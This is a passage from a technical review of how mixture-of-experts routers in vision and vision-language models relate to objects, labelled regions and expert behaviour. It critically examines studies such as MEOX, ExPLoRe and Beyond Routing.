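Even if the routes contain a fairly good outline of each object, the network might not use it to classify the image. In the final layers of Huang and Chang's counting network, a simple probe could read the number of objects from a single object patch with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's vector no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the object patches, yet replacing their vectors changed the answer. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. A successful reconstruction can therefore overstate or understate how much a route matters.

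This objection is weaker for a DNA, because its routes determine which patches can exchange information. The routes therefore help produce the answer even if no later module uses the outline itself. A DNA also classifies the image by averaging all its patch vectors, so every patch contributes directly. The counting network computed its answer from a separate summary token, so its object patches could become irrelevant near the end.

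This makes it likely that the routes matter in general, but it doesn't mean the groups are objects. If the bird's outline and interior take different paths, they can't exchange information at the steps where those paths use different modules, so the network isn't treating the bird as a unit at those steps. It's also uncertain how much a network gains from keeping attention within objects. In a transformer without routing, Li and colleagues found only a modest correlation between attention weights and their same-object signal, about 0.16 to 0.20 in the middle layers.

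### A test of the hypothesis

The most direct test would be to use photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and compare pairs of patches from the same object with pairs from different objects. If the routes segment objects, same-object pairs should share modules more often.

A test of whether paths segment objects would have to compare pairs of patches that are equally far apart. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) repeated the probe experiment and found that the probe's success depends heavily on distance. For two patches of a large object, the average estimated probability of belonging together fell from 0.74 when they were close to 0.50 when they were far apart. A probe that mostly links neighbours can score well, since patches from the same object are usually close together. A DNA could score well in the same way, because neighbouring patches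 tend to share routes.

The test should also include two objects of the same class, such as two birds side by side. Singal found that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating these than objects of different classes. If a DNA sent both birds along the same path, its routes would be grouping patches by class rather than by object. The test would need the usual control for visual similarity and comparison with an untrained network.

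As of early December 2026, no follow-up appears to have run this test on a DNA. *MEOX* (2026) and *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation* (2026) do compare routes with labelled regions, but in other kinds of network.

A good score wouldn't show whether the network uses the grouping. Li and colleagues tried two interventions that could be adapted to test this. They isolated the part of each patch's vector that indicated which object the patch belonged to. When they shuffled these parts among the patches, a measure of how well the network's features could separate individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. When they replaced each part with the average for the patch's true object, the measure rose to 37.0. They note that this doesn't establish a causal link to performance on other tasks.

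One could test whether a DNA relies on its routes to keep objects apart by changing which patches attend to each other, while still applying to each patch the weights of the module its router chose. One grouping would follow the human-drawn outlines, and the other would use groups of the same sizes that cut across them. If the network does rely on its routes this way, its classifications should change much less under the first grouping than under the second.

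## Comparing routing maps with labelled image regions

Cowsik and colleagues based their segmentation hypothesis on a handful of photographs. Other researchers have compared routes with labelled image regions, but in other kinds of network. How closely the routes match the regions seems to depend a good deal on the training objective.

### Experts in a street-scene network

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. In *Design and Behavior of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Layers in CNN-based Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues took six convolutional segmentation networks and replaced one convolutional layer in each, usually near the output, with eight experts of the same design and a router that picks two of them at a time. They trained the networks on street scenes, including the Cityscapes collection, which has labels for 19 classes.

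The router divides the layer's feature map into a 3 × 3 grid and chooses two experts for each cell. Cells this large can't follow the outline of an object. One cell may contain road, a parked car and part of a building, and the same two experts process all of it.

A finer grid would give a more detailed routing map, but it lowered several networks' scores. Pavlitska and colleagues scored each network by the overlap between predicted and labelled regions, averaged over the classes, with 100 for a perfect match. ENet, a small network, scored 51.8 without experts, 55.7 with a 3 × 3 grid and 51.3 with a 48 × 48 grid. U-Net fell from 64.9 without experts to 16.5 with a 96 × 96 grid.

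Heat maps showed how often each expert processed each class, so that routes could be compared with labels. When a network used many experts, small classes such as people, riders and traffic signs differed more clearly in which experts processed them. When it relied on a few experts, roads and buildings dominated the map.

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that the experts specialise by both position and meaning, but the heat maps can't separate the two. Road fills the bottom of almost every street scene, so an expert that always took the bottom row of the grid would look like a road expert. A cell with a traffic sign usually also contains whatever is behind the sign. One control would be to shuffle the assignments only among cells at the same position in different images. If this removed an association between experts and labels, that association would have to come from more than position.

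### Even use and meaningful use

Pavlitska and colleagues also measured how evenly each network used its experts, with a score called normalized routing entropy:

NRE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

pᵢ is expert i's share of all the routing choices and n is the number of experts. Suppose one of eight experts takes 80% of the choices and the other seven share the remaining 20% equally, so that each takes about 2.9%. With natural logarithms, the large expert contributes 0.179 to the sum and the other seven contribute 0.711 together. The total is 0.890, and dividing it by log 8, which is 2.079, gives 0.43. If one expert took everything the score would be 0, and if all eight took equal shares it would be 1.

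A router that picks experts at random also scores 1, as does one that sends each of eight equally common classes to a different expert. A low score can show that a few experts process most of the input, but a high score is not evidence that the routes are meaningful.

The score depended heavily on the balancing loss. Pavlitska and colleagues compared three. The switch loss is the load-balancing loss from *Switch Transformers*, the importance loss penalises differences in the experts' total gate weight, and the entropy loss rewards a wide spread of assignments. These are the segmentation scores on Cityscapes, with the routing entropy in brackets where they report it:

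| Network | No experts | Experts, no balancing | Switch loss | Importance loss | Entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENet | 51.8 | 55.7 | 54.6 (0.93) | 53.3 (0.58) | 55.7 (0.89) |
| ERFNet | 60.7 | 59.4 | 60.9 (0.97) | 62.1 (0.81) | 62.0 (0.84) |
| U-Net | 64.9 | 57.0 | 65.2 (0.99) | 67.2 (0.99) | 63.9 (0.99) |
| LR-ASPP | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.5 (1.00) | 67.4 (0.77) | 68.6 (0.95) |
| DeepLabv3+ | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.3 (0.97) | 77.6 (0.96) | 77.6 (0.86) |
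| PSPNet | 73.1 | 70.4 | 75.5 (0.97) | 76.3 (0.97) | 75.6 (0.92) |

The switch loss gave the most even routing in every network, and its heat maps show several active experts. The evidence on the other two losses is inconsistent. Pavlitska and colleagues describe about three dominant experts in the heat maps for the importance loss and an even stronger collapse for the entropy loss. But routing entropy was lower with the importance loss than with the entropy loss in three of the six networks, and it never fell below 0.84 with the entropy loss, which is too high to suggest a collapse.

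Without a balancing loss, a single expert dominated, so a routing map would have nearly the same colour everywhere. ENet and DeepLabv3+ still segmented as well as they did with any of the balancing losses. The switch loss gave the most varied maps but didn't give the best segmentation in any of the six networks. Much of the variety in a routing map can therefore come from the balancing loss, and the network may not need that variety to segment well.

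### Land cover and shuffled routes

A fixed layout is less of a problem in satellite images, since water or forest can appear anywhere in the frame. For *MEOX*, Albughdadi trained a small transformer without land-cover labels, by hiding three quarters of the patches in optical and radar images of the Earth and having the network reconstruct them. Each patch covers only 4 × 4 pixels and goes to two of the three to five experts in each of the 15 layers.

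Albughdadi used an existing map to label each patch in 128 images with its most common land-cover class, then measured the association between this class and the patch's top expert using normalized mutual information. This measure is 0 if the class gives no information about the expert and 1 if each determines the other. For comparison, Albughdadi repeated the measurement with shuffled assignments.

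The association with land cover was between 0.027 and 0.123, depending on the layer. With shuffled assignments it was at most 0.0003, so the actual routes clearly follow land cover to some extent. The association with a patch's position was much weaker. In the last layer it was 0.0062, against 0.0056 for shuffled assignments. (The shuffled value is higher here because there are 256 positions, and with so many categories some association arises by chance.)

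Even the strongest association with land cover is modest. With two equally common classes and two experts, the score would be about 0.12 if each expert received 70% of one class and 30% of the other, and about 0.03 if the split were 60% and 40%. Colouring the patches by expert would show a tendency for forest and water to differ, but it would not produce a land-cover map.

Appearance alone could also explain this tendency, since water and forest differ in colour and in how they reflect radar, and Albughdadi didn't test an untrained network. The association was strongest in the third of the 15 layers, which would fit a response to simple properties of the surface.

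Albughdadi also tested whether the experts matter by setting the output of one expert at a time to zero, without changing the router's choices. On eight images, the reconstruction loss with all experts intact was 0.0893. Removing any expert from the first layer raised the loss by 2.4 to 3.7%. In a middle layer, the increase was less than 1%. In the last layer, removing one expert raised the loss by 3.6%, while removing any other raised it by no more than about 1%.

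The experts evidently contribute to the reconstruction, at least for these eight images. But a patch that loses an expert loses part of its processing, regardless of how the router chose that expert. Albughdadi doesn't report the loss when patches go to a different expert. The removal results also leave out the layer with the strongest link to land cover. Experts in the early layers gave fairly similar outputs for the same patches, so swapping those experts might make little difference.

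Brain scans show why the position test is useful. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 16 experts to predict hidden parts of brain scans, again without labels. Different experts processed different anatomical regions, and most experts divided their work unevenly between brain and empty background. However, Huang and colleagues had first aligned every scan to the same template, so each anatomical region appeared in nearly the same place. An expert that responded only to position would therefore produce the same map as one that recognised anatomy.

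### Letting the router change the loss

Albughdadi and Huang and colleagues gave their routers no direct reason to separate one kind of region from another. Georgiou, Tang and Qi (2026), in *ExPLoRe*, did so by using the router's weights in the training loss. They trained a vision transformer to imitate CLIP, a network that had learned to match images with captions. The main version has two experts and uses soft routing. The weights that one of the experts gives to the patches when blending them also determine how much each patch counts in the loss:

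loss = (D₁ℓ₁ + D₂ℓ₂ + …) / (D₁ + D₂ + …)

ℓᵢ measures how badly the network imitates CLIP on patch i, and Dᵢ is the expert's weight for that patch. Because training adjusts the router to reduce this loss, the router learns which patches to emphasise. In a control version, Georgiou and colleagues computed the same loss but kept it from adjusting the router through the weights.

Heat maps show the weights for four photographs. In the coupled version, one expert's high weights follow the body of a dog, a horse or a bird, while the other expert's weights form a complementary pattern. In the control version, both patterns are more scattered.

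They also calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high if tokens assigned to the same expert have similar vectors and tokens assigned to different experts don't. In the last expert layer, where the coupling applies, the coupled version scored 0.505. The control scored 0 because every token in that layer had the same top expert. Two blocks earlier, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.17 and 0.15. This is good evidence that the loss changed the routing in the layer where it acted directly on the router.

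The score is calculated without outlines of the animals, so it doesn't measure whether the experts' regions match them. An overlap score between the heat maps and hand-drawn outlines would measure that. The score also may not reflect a division among patches. Georgiou and colleagues report that in this layer the second expert gave 91 to 95% of its weight to a token that summarises the whole image. That would leave less than a tenth of its weight for all the patches together, so nearly every patch would have the first expert as its top expert. If the calculation included the summary token, the 0.505 could largely reflect the difference between that token and the patches.

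The router can reduce the loss just by giving more weight to patches on which the network already does well, so a high weight on an animal doesn't necessarily mean that the animal matters most for recognising the image. Suppose two patches have errors of 0.2 and 0.6. Equal weights give a loss of 0.4, while weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a loss of 0.3. In the coupled version, patches with higher weights tended to have lower errors, with a correlation of −0.60, compared with −0.19 in the control.

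To limit this, Georgiou and colleagues added a term that pushes the weights towards equality. When they made this term very weak, the weighted loss fell to 13% of the unweighted loss, and the features became much worse for classification. The heat maps may therefore show where the network can easily imitate CLIP, which in these photographs may happen to be the animal.

Coupling raised accuracy from 73.8% in the control to 75.4% when each image was classified by the labels of the images most similar to it. A network with no experts reached 75.7% on this test, but with a trained classifier on top, it reached 76.2% and the coupled network reached 79.6%.

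### Guiding the router with classes or clusters

Ordinary and guided routers can also be compared in image generators. A diffusion transformer starts from noise and turns it into a picture step by step, usually for a given class. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Routing Matters in MoE*, argue that ordinary routers do poorly in these networks because image tokens are too similar. They divided the distance between classes by the distance within them, and got 19.3 for a language model's tokens but only 0.75 for a diffusion transformer's.

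The gap exists partly because the language model received only class names, whereas a picture of a class also contains patches of grass, sky or wall that could belong to many other classes. These patches are still a real difficulty for a router, which has to work with them.

Wei and colleagues then compared several ways of routing. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better ones:

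| Network | Distance |
|---|---|
| No experts | 9.02 |
| Ordinary router | 8.94 |
| Router trained on class labels | 5.91 |
| Routing by clusters | 6.24 |

The version with class labels groups the 1,000 ImageNet classes into broader ones and trains the router to send each group to its own expert. Sorting images by content can help a generator, but this router sends each whole image to one expert, so it can't produce a map of the objects in it.

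Routing by clusters works on single patches and needs no labels. The network keeps one centre per expert, sends each patch to the expert with the nearest centre, and then moves each centre to the average of its patches. On its own, this grouping scored 8.75, hardly better than the ordinary router. The score improved to 6.24, nearly as good as with labels, when Wei and colleagues added a separate expert for the steps run without a class, which generators of this kind use to strengthen the influence of the class.

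The final design gives better evidence that grouping patches helps. Each expert has a learned vector, and each patch goes to the expert whose vector is most similar to its own. This alone lowered the distance from 9.02 to 7.92. Adding a loss that pulls each expert's vector towards the average of its patches and pushes it away from those of the other experts lowered the distance to 6.75, and the separate expert lowered it to 6.39. A conventional load-balancing loss worsened it slightly to 6.53, perhaps because using the experts equally conflicts with grouping patches by similarity.

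A plot of the patches shows tidy clusters for this design and mixed ones for an ordinary router. Tidy clusters are close to what the added loss optimizes for. Similar patches also need not belong to the same object, so the router might well send white fur and snow to the same expert but a dog's fur and nose to different ones.

### How much the training signal matters

The most object-like routing maps come from a network trained on detailed labels. *Point-MoE* (2025) describes a network that assigns a class to every point in a 3D scan. Its early layers separated horizontal surfaces from vertical ones. In the later layers, the routes closely resembled the final segmentation, and particular experts were consistently active on roads, vehicles and trees.

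However, the labels may not have taught the router anything directly. By the later layers, the vectors of such a network already contain most of the information needed to identify each point's class, so a router could follow the classes even if separating them had no benefit. A routing map that resembles a segmentation is therefore weak evidence that the routing performed the segmentation.

Routes can follow content without labels. *MEOX* found a weak link between routes and land cover without using them. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, experts trained on unlabelled drawings formed groups that largely matched the true classes. A simple classifier could predict a drawing's expert from its vector 93.4% of the time, but its class only 85.1% of the time. Some of that difference is expected, since a router also bases its choice on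 a vector, and the drawings had no background that could affect its choice.

Training that acts directly on the router seems to have a stronger effect. Coupling the router to the loss changed the maps in *ExPLoRe*, and the outline penalty changed those of Min and colleagues' soft experts. But nobody in these studies trained the same network with and without region labels and scored both sets of routes against outlines, so how much the labels contribute is unknown.

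Cowsik and colleagues trained their distributed neural architectures with one label per photograph, and nothing in the training rewarded the routers for separating objects. The routes probably follow content to some degree, but on this evidence a partial association like the one in *MEOX* seems more likely than a clean division into objects.

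## When the router and the expert prefer different images

A router's choices show which images or patches an expert receives. Even if those choices closely matched image content, they would not show what the expert does with its inputs. An expert that receives mostly images of animals might respond to fur, or to the grass around the animals. Most studies of vision models infer an expert's role from the router's choices alone, as Riquelme and colleagues did with their heat maps of experts and classes. In *Beyond Routing* (May 2026), Tangtartharakul and Storrs also examined the experts' outputs. They found that the router's score for an expert poorly predicted how strongly that expert responded, and concluded that routing alone "systematically mischaracterises what experts encode".

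### A network trained without labels

Their convolutional network has five blocks of layers. Every image goes through the first three blocks, and a router then picks two experts from a pool of 4, 8 or 16. Each expert has its own copy of the last two blocks and a small readout network that produces a vector. The network outputs the sum of the two chosen experts' vectors, each multiplied by its gate weight. The router averages its features over the whole image before scoring the experts, so its choices contain no information about regions.

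Adding experts normally makes a network larger, so Tangtartharakul and Storrs divided the width of each expert by the square root of the number of experts. Each expert's vector has 128 numbers in the four-expert model and 64 in the sixteen-expert model, and all the models have about 46 million parameters.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs trained ten models of each size, starting from different random weights, on 100,000 unlabelled photographs from the STL-10 collection. At each training step, the procedure makes two altered copies of a photograph by cropping, flipping, recolouring or blurring it. The network learns to give the two copies similar outputs and to give different photographs different outputs. No class labels influence the experts, although a balancing penalty discourages the router from favouring a few of them.

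The two copies of a photograph often went to the same pair of experts, although the training doesn't require this. On average this happened for 79% of photographs with four experts, 58% with eight and 45% with sixteen. If the router picked pairs at random, the rates would be 17%, 3.6% and 0.8%.

This baseline is too low if the router uses some pairs more than others. For example, if half the photographs showed animals, and the router sent those to one pair and the rest to another, two unrelated photographs would go to the same pair half the time. Some experts in the four-expert model received similar classes, so it would be fairer to compare the 79% with how often copies of different photographs go to the same pair.

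### Measuring the router and the expert separately

The first measurement is the router's score for each expert, before the softmax turns the scores into gate weights. The second is the size of the expert's response, meaning the length of its vector z:

size = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²)

Tangtartharakul and Storrs bypassed the router and ran every image through every expert to get each expert's response. The vectors (3, 4) and (0, 5) are different, but both have a size of 5.

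They used two sets of test images. One contains 8,000 labelled photographs from STL-10. *stl10 datset*, git-disl's description of the collection, lists its ten classes as aeroplanes, birds, cars, cats, deer, dogs, horses, monkeys, ships and trucks. The other, THINGS, has 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of everyday object.

THINGS also includes data on how people compare objects. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) report that 12,340 participants looked at three objects at a time and picked the one least like the others. From 4.7 million such choices, the researchers calculated 66 non-negative numbers for each object. Each number measures one property, such as how metallic the object is or how strongly people associate it with animals.

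These numbers predicted 64% of the choices held back for testing. Guessing would get a third right, and disagreement between people limits any such prediction to about 68%. The 66 dimensions therefore capture most of what people agree on when they compare these objects, and describe the objects in much finer detail than ten class labels do.

### The deer expert

On the STL-10 photographs, most experts received mainly animals or mainly vehicles, and the three images that the router scored highest for an expert often came from one class. From the routes alone, someone might conclude that the network has experts for trucks, birds and planes.

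The sizes of the experts' responses to these photographs also suggested preferences for particular classes. One expert responded most strongly to deer. But when Tangtartharakul and Storrs ran the THINGS photographs through the same expert, it responded most strongly to images with a fine, grainy texture, whatever they showed. The deer photographs had apparently produced large responses because they had this texture.

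Both results in this example measure the size of the expert's response, on different test images, so they don't compare the router with the expert. The router's score for this expert might also have tracked texture on the THINGS photographs. The example does show that a test set with few classes can make a response to texture look like a response to deer. Heat maps of routes by class have the same problem, since a router that responds to texture would also appear to have chosen an expert for deer.

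### Human dimensions and the two measurements

The direct comparison uses one photograph of each of the 1,854 objects. Tangtartharakul and Storrs used the 66 human dimensions to fit two linear models, one predicting the router's score for an expert and the other predicting the size of the expert's response. They tested both models on objects left out of the fitting. A model that explains 100% of the variance predicts every value exactly, and one that explains 0% does no better than always guessing the average.

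These are the three dimensions with the largest weights for each expert in a four-expert model, with the share of variance that all the dimensions explain together:

| Expert | Router's score | Variance explained | Size of the response | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Furnishing, electronics, metallic | 47.5% | Electronics, black, transport | 14.4% |
| 1 | Animals, powdery or earthy, food | 53.1% | Fine-grained pattern, repetitive or spiky, animals | 12.5% |
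| 2 | Furnishing, transport, electronics | 53.8% | Transport, long and thin, electronics | 20.0% |
| 3 | Animals, food, body parts | 41.6% | Animals, body parts, flying or sky | 14.4% |

The human dimensions explain 42 to 54% of the variance in the router's scores but only 13 to 20% of the variance in the experts' responses. The difference in content is clearest for Expert 1, whose router score mainly tracks animals while its response mainly tracks fine patterns.

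The two lists still overlap for every expert. Electronics appears in both lists for expert 0, and animals in both for expert 1. Experts 2 and 3 each have two dimensions that appear in both lists, so for them the router's scores give an incomplete but mostly accurate description of what produces a large response.

The gap between the percentages is also smaller in some of the other models. With sixteen experts, the dimensions explain about 25 to 55% of the variance in router scores and about 10 to 35% of the variance in expert responses. For one expert, the two figures are almost equal, at 30% and 29%.

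Some of the gap may come from how response size is calculated. Suppose an expert's vector held a single number, 2 for every animal and −2 for every vehicle. The expert would separate animals from vehicles perfectly, but its response size would be 2 for both, and the animal dimension would explain none of the variance. The router's score keeps its sign, so a linear model can predict it more easily.

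The linear model also allows no negative weights. If an expert responds to everything except animals, the model can't lower its prediction for animals, so it has to raise it for furniture, tools and every other kind of object. This restriction applies to both measurements, but it means a low percentage doesn't show that an expert doesn't respond to what people notice.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs also plotted the router's scores against the sizes of the experts' responses to the STL-10 photographs and found no linear relation for any expert. This comparison doesn't depend on the human dimensions, so it is better evidence that the two measurements differ.

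### What a large response means

Response size may not be the right measure of what an expert does. The router sends each image to two of sixteen experts, so with roughly even use, each expert learns from only about an eighth of the training images. When all the test images go through one expert, the router would have sent about seven eighths of them elsewhere. Training never directly shaped the expert's responses to those images. The router doesn't have this problem, because it scored every image during training.

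An expert's strong response to a grainy photograph is little evidence of what happens in the working network if the router never sends such photographs to that expert. One could check this by ranking only the images the router sends to the expert. In the four-expert model, that would leave about 900 of the 1,854 object photographs per expert, which should be enough to show whether the response to fine patterns persists. Tangtartharakul and Storrs report results only for all the images together.

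Response size may also partly reflect how familiar an image is. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied networks trained with the same kind of loss, which depends on the direction of the output vectors but not their length. They show that each training step pushes a vector at a right angle to itself, which makes it longer. For example, a vector of length 3 pushed sideways by 1 grows to √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16. Images of kinds that are common in training get more of these pushes, so their vectors tend to become longer.

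Consistent with this, Draganov and colleagues found that networks trained on one set of photographs gave shorter vectors for a different set. Images with longer vectors were also easier to classify correctly. In the expert models, a weak response to trucks might therefore mean that the expert was trained on few images of trucks, rather than that it is tuned to something else.

But familiarity can't be the whole explanation. An expert should be most familiar with the images the router sends it, so if familiarity alone determined response size, router scores and responses should have agreed more closely. The link to Draganov and colleagues' result is also indirect, because in the expert models another small network processes the combined output before the loss is calculated.

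Even when an image reaches an expert, the size of the expert's response doesn't alone determine its contribution to the output, because the response is multiplied by the gate weight. An expert with a gate weight of 0.8 and a response of size 1 contributes a vector of size 0.8, while an expert with a gate weight of 0.2 and a response of size 5 contributes a vector of size 1. An expert that the router didn't choose contributes nothing, however strongly it responds when forced to process the image.

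The router's scores have a similar limitation, since only their order within each image decides which experts run. An expert with a score of 3 runs if the other scores are 2, 1 and 0, but not if two of them are 4 and 5. An image can therefore score higher for an expert than almost any other image does and still go to two other experts. Multiplying gate weight by response size for only the images each expert receives would avoid both problems.

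Language models also give mixed evidence on whether the size of an expert's response shows how well it suits an input. In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary training doesn't force the router's choices to match what the experts do well, and they treat a large response inside an expert as a sign of a good match. In *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) removed the routers from two trained models and ran the experts with the largest responses instead. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 70.4% to 66.7% in one model, but from 78.2% to 29.7% in the other.

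### From responses to decisions

The network in *Beyond Routing* produces a vector for each image, not a label such as "deer", so there is no classification decision for an expert to cause. Tangtartharakul and Storrs also don't report how the final vector changes when one expert replaces another. Their results describe what experts respond to, but can't show which features drive a decision.

Measuring an expert by its accuracy can lead to a different conclusion. In one of Pavlitska and colleagues' image classifiers, the router tended to send images of a class to the expert that was more accurate on that class, so its routes were a good guide to what each expert could do. The two studies are consistent, because an expert could classify deer well while responding most strongly to grain.

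Routes correctly show which images an expert receives, so the claim that routing systematically mischaracterises experts is too strong. But the study establishes that routes can't replace examining the expert directly, since two experts that receive similar images can respond most strongly to different features.

### Similar information in every expert

Tangtartharakul and Storrs next tested how well each expert's vectors distinguish categories. They forced all the STL-10 test photographs through each of the four experts in one model. For every expert and every pair of classes, they trained a simple classifier on the expert's vectors to tell the two classes apart. They repeated this with 27 broader categories of THINGS objects.

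All four experts separated living from non-living things well. They also distinguished categories within each group, such as different kinds of animal, though less well. The pattern of easy and hard pairs was very similar across experts, even though each expert responded most to different images.

An expert that receives few trucks from the router still produces vectors that a classifier can use to tell trucks from ships. A dark cell for trucks in a class heat map therefore shows that the expert rarely processes them, but not that it is unable to.

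This result is more reliable than the comparison of response sizes because the classifiers use the whole vector, including its direction, which response size discards. But much of the information probably comes from the first three blocks, which every expert shares. An expert with random weights might also preserve enough of it for a classifier to separate the categories. Replacing a trained expert with a random one, while keeping the shared blocks, would show how much the experts add.

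### Living and non-living things across training runs

If an expert's specialisation depended on the accidents of one training run, explaining it would say little about how such networks work in general. The experts' numbers are arbitrary, so Tangtartharakul and Storrs matched experts across runs in another way, in three steps:

1. For each expert, they calculated the distance between its vectors for every pair of the 1,854 object photographs, which gives about 1.7 million distances.
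2. They compared the order of these distances between experts. Two experts agree if, for example, both place a cat closer to a dog than to a lamp.
3. They grouped the experts from all ten runs by this agreement, trying every number of groups from 2 to 15 and keeping the number that separated the groups best.

In the four-expert models, the method found two groups of experts. One group responded most strongly to living, organic and irregularly textured things, and the other mostly to artificial objects with geometric shapes. The same split dominated in the models with eight and sixteen experts.

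The search started at two groups, so the method couldn't have found just one. Finding two is therefore weak evidence that the experts divide into separate types, especially since the category tests found them so similar. The stronger evidence is that the division had the same content in run after run.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs suggest that this split is the largest source of variation in natural images, and that any system trained to tell images apart would therefore tend to learn it. They note that the human visual system also distinguishes living from non-living things. A simpler explanation is that the difference between animals and vehicles is likely to be the main one in the training photographs. All ten labelled classes of STL-10 are animals or vehicles, and git-disl describes the unlabelled photographs as adding other animals, such as bears and rabbits, and other vehicles, such as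 trains and buses.

The ten runs show that the split between living and non-living things doesn't depend on the random starting weights, but all of them used the same photographs. Tangtartharakul and Storrs acknowledge that specialisation probably depends on the training images. Training on a collection with many plants, foods and buildings would test whether this split remains the main one. Animals tend to appear in front of grass or leaves, and vehicles in front of roads, sky or water, so the experts may divide the photographs partly by background.

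### Groupings that differ from human labels

Another way to judge an expert is by how well it handles the images it receives. The drawing study mentioned earlier, *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, makes this possible because each expert's job is to redraw an image. Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis trained the network on 350,000 sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. An encoder compresses each sketch into 32 numbers, which the router uses to choose one of several experts. The chosen expert is a decoder that redraws the sketch from the same numbers.

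During training, every decoder redraws every sketch, and the network adds up the results, weighted by the router's probabilities. One penalty pushes the router to give nearly all the weight for each sketch to one decoder, so that the network still works when only that decoder runs. Another penalty encourages the router to use the decoders evenly across sketches.

Nikolic and colleagues compared this network with one whose router they had trained to send each of the five classes to its own decoder. The network that learned its own groups had a reconstruction error of 15.7 at its best, with seven active decoders, compared with 16.6 for the network trained on the labels, which used five. The extra decoders favour the learned groups, but the network that learned them also did better with most other numbers of decoders.

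The learned groups reflected the classes, with Nikolic and colleagues reporting a correlation of 0.80 between a sketch's expert and its label. Where the groups and classes differed, the differences mostly made visual sense. Some people draw a cat as a round face with two eyes, and the router sent such cats to the decoder for faces, which may well be the best decoder for them.

Another experiment suggests why grouping by appearance helps. One decoder trained on 17,500 sketches from all five classes had an error of 24.0. When the researchers trained the same network on the same number of sketches from a single class at a time, the average error was 18.4. With 20 times as many sketches from all five classes, the error was 17.7. Limiting the decoder to one class helped almost as much as giving it 20 times as many mixed sketches, so a router that groups similar sketches probably makes each decoder's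 task easier.

The results come from small, simple drawings, and about half the available decoders stayed inactive during training. The comparison also uses separately trained networks, so it shows that the learned groups were useful overall, but not that the router chose the best decoder for a particular sketch. Running a sketch of a face-like cat through each trained decoder and comparing the errors would test that. If the decoder for faces redrew the sketch best, the router's choice of that decoder would match what the decoder does well, even though the sketch is labeled "cat".

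## Routing of image tokens in vision-language models

Vision-language models, unlike the network in *Beyond Routing*, answer questions about images, so their routes can be compared with their answers. An image encoder turns the picture into tokens, which the model processes in one sequence with the question's tokens. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in mixture-of-experts versions, both kinds of token go to the same pool of experts, and the router scores each token without a label marking it as image or text.

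The experts still specialize to some extent by type of input. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the main model in this work, has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 in all, and sends each token to eight experts per layer. In a sample with equal numbers of image patches and text tokens, *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* found 462 experts that received at most 5% of their tokens from text.

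In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) changed a model's routing to improve its reasoning about images. In *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) used a model's routing, without changing it, to predict when the model was about to describe something that wasn't in the picture.

### Problems that a model solves only as text

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a beanstalk starts at 4 feet, doubles in height every day and has to outgrow a window 20 feet up. The answer is three days (8, 16, 32). Qwen3-VL solved the problem when it was given as text but not when it was given as pictures. From the pictures, it extracted all the numbers correctly but counted the starting height as day 1 and answered four.

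To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues turned 500 maths problems into images. Qwen3-VL solved 92.8% of them as text, 89.0% as images in a printed font, 88.2% in a handwriting font and 87.4% in the handwriting font over a grid. Another language model classified the errors on problems that Qwen3-VL had solved as text but not as images. For the printed version, it classified 15 of the 22 errors as reasoning failures and seven as misreadings. The proportions were similar for the other two versions.

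### Finding a subject's experts

Xu and colleagues identify the experts for a subject by how often the router uses them. They count an expert as a maths expert if the share of tokens it processes in maths problems exceeds its share in everyday instructions by more than 0.3. To find visual experts, they compare images of the everyday instructions with the same instructions as text, using a threshold of 0.2.

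Only a few of the 128 experts in any layer qualified. The maths experts were mostly in layers 6 to 42, which Xu and colleagues call the middle layers, although these are about three quarters of the network. The visual experts were mostly in the first and last layers. These labels again describe which tokens the experts receive, not what the experts do with them.

They then compared how the model routes the image and text versions of the same problem. For each layer, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of expert frequencies:

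JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

pᵢ is expert i's share of the routing choices for the text, qᵢ is its share for the image, and mᵢ is the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the versions have no experts in common. If the text used experts A and B equally and the image used A and C equally, it would be 0.5.

The divergence was largest in the first and last layers and smallest in the middle. However, the three image versions differed mainly in layers 6 to 42, where the versions with lower accuracy were routed less like the text. Xu and colleagues infer that images divert the router from the experts needed for reasoning, which they call routing distraction.

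This correlation is weak evidence, since it rests on three versions whose scores are only four problems apart. Handwriting and grid lines could have both changed the routes and lowered the accuracy, without the change in routes causing the drop. The measurement covers only the tokens of the problem, not those of the answer, where the model works through the steps. It also compares all the experts together, so it doesn't show that the maths experts were used less.

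### Raising the weight of those experts

The intervention is better evidence. At each chosen layer, Xu and colleagues add a bonus to the router's score for every expert in the subject:

r′ = r + λ · s

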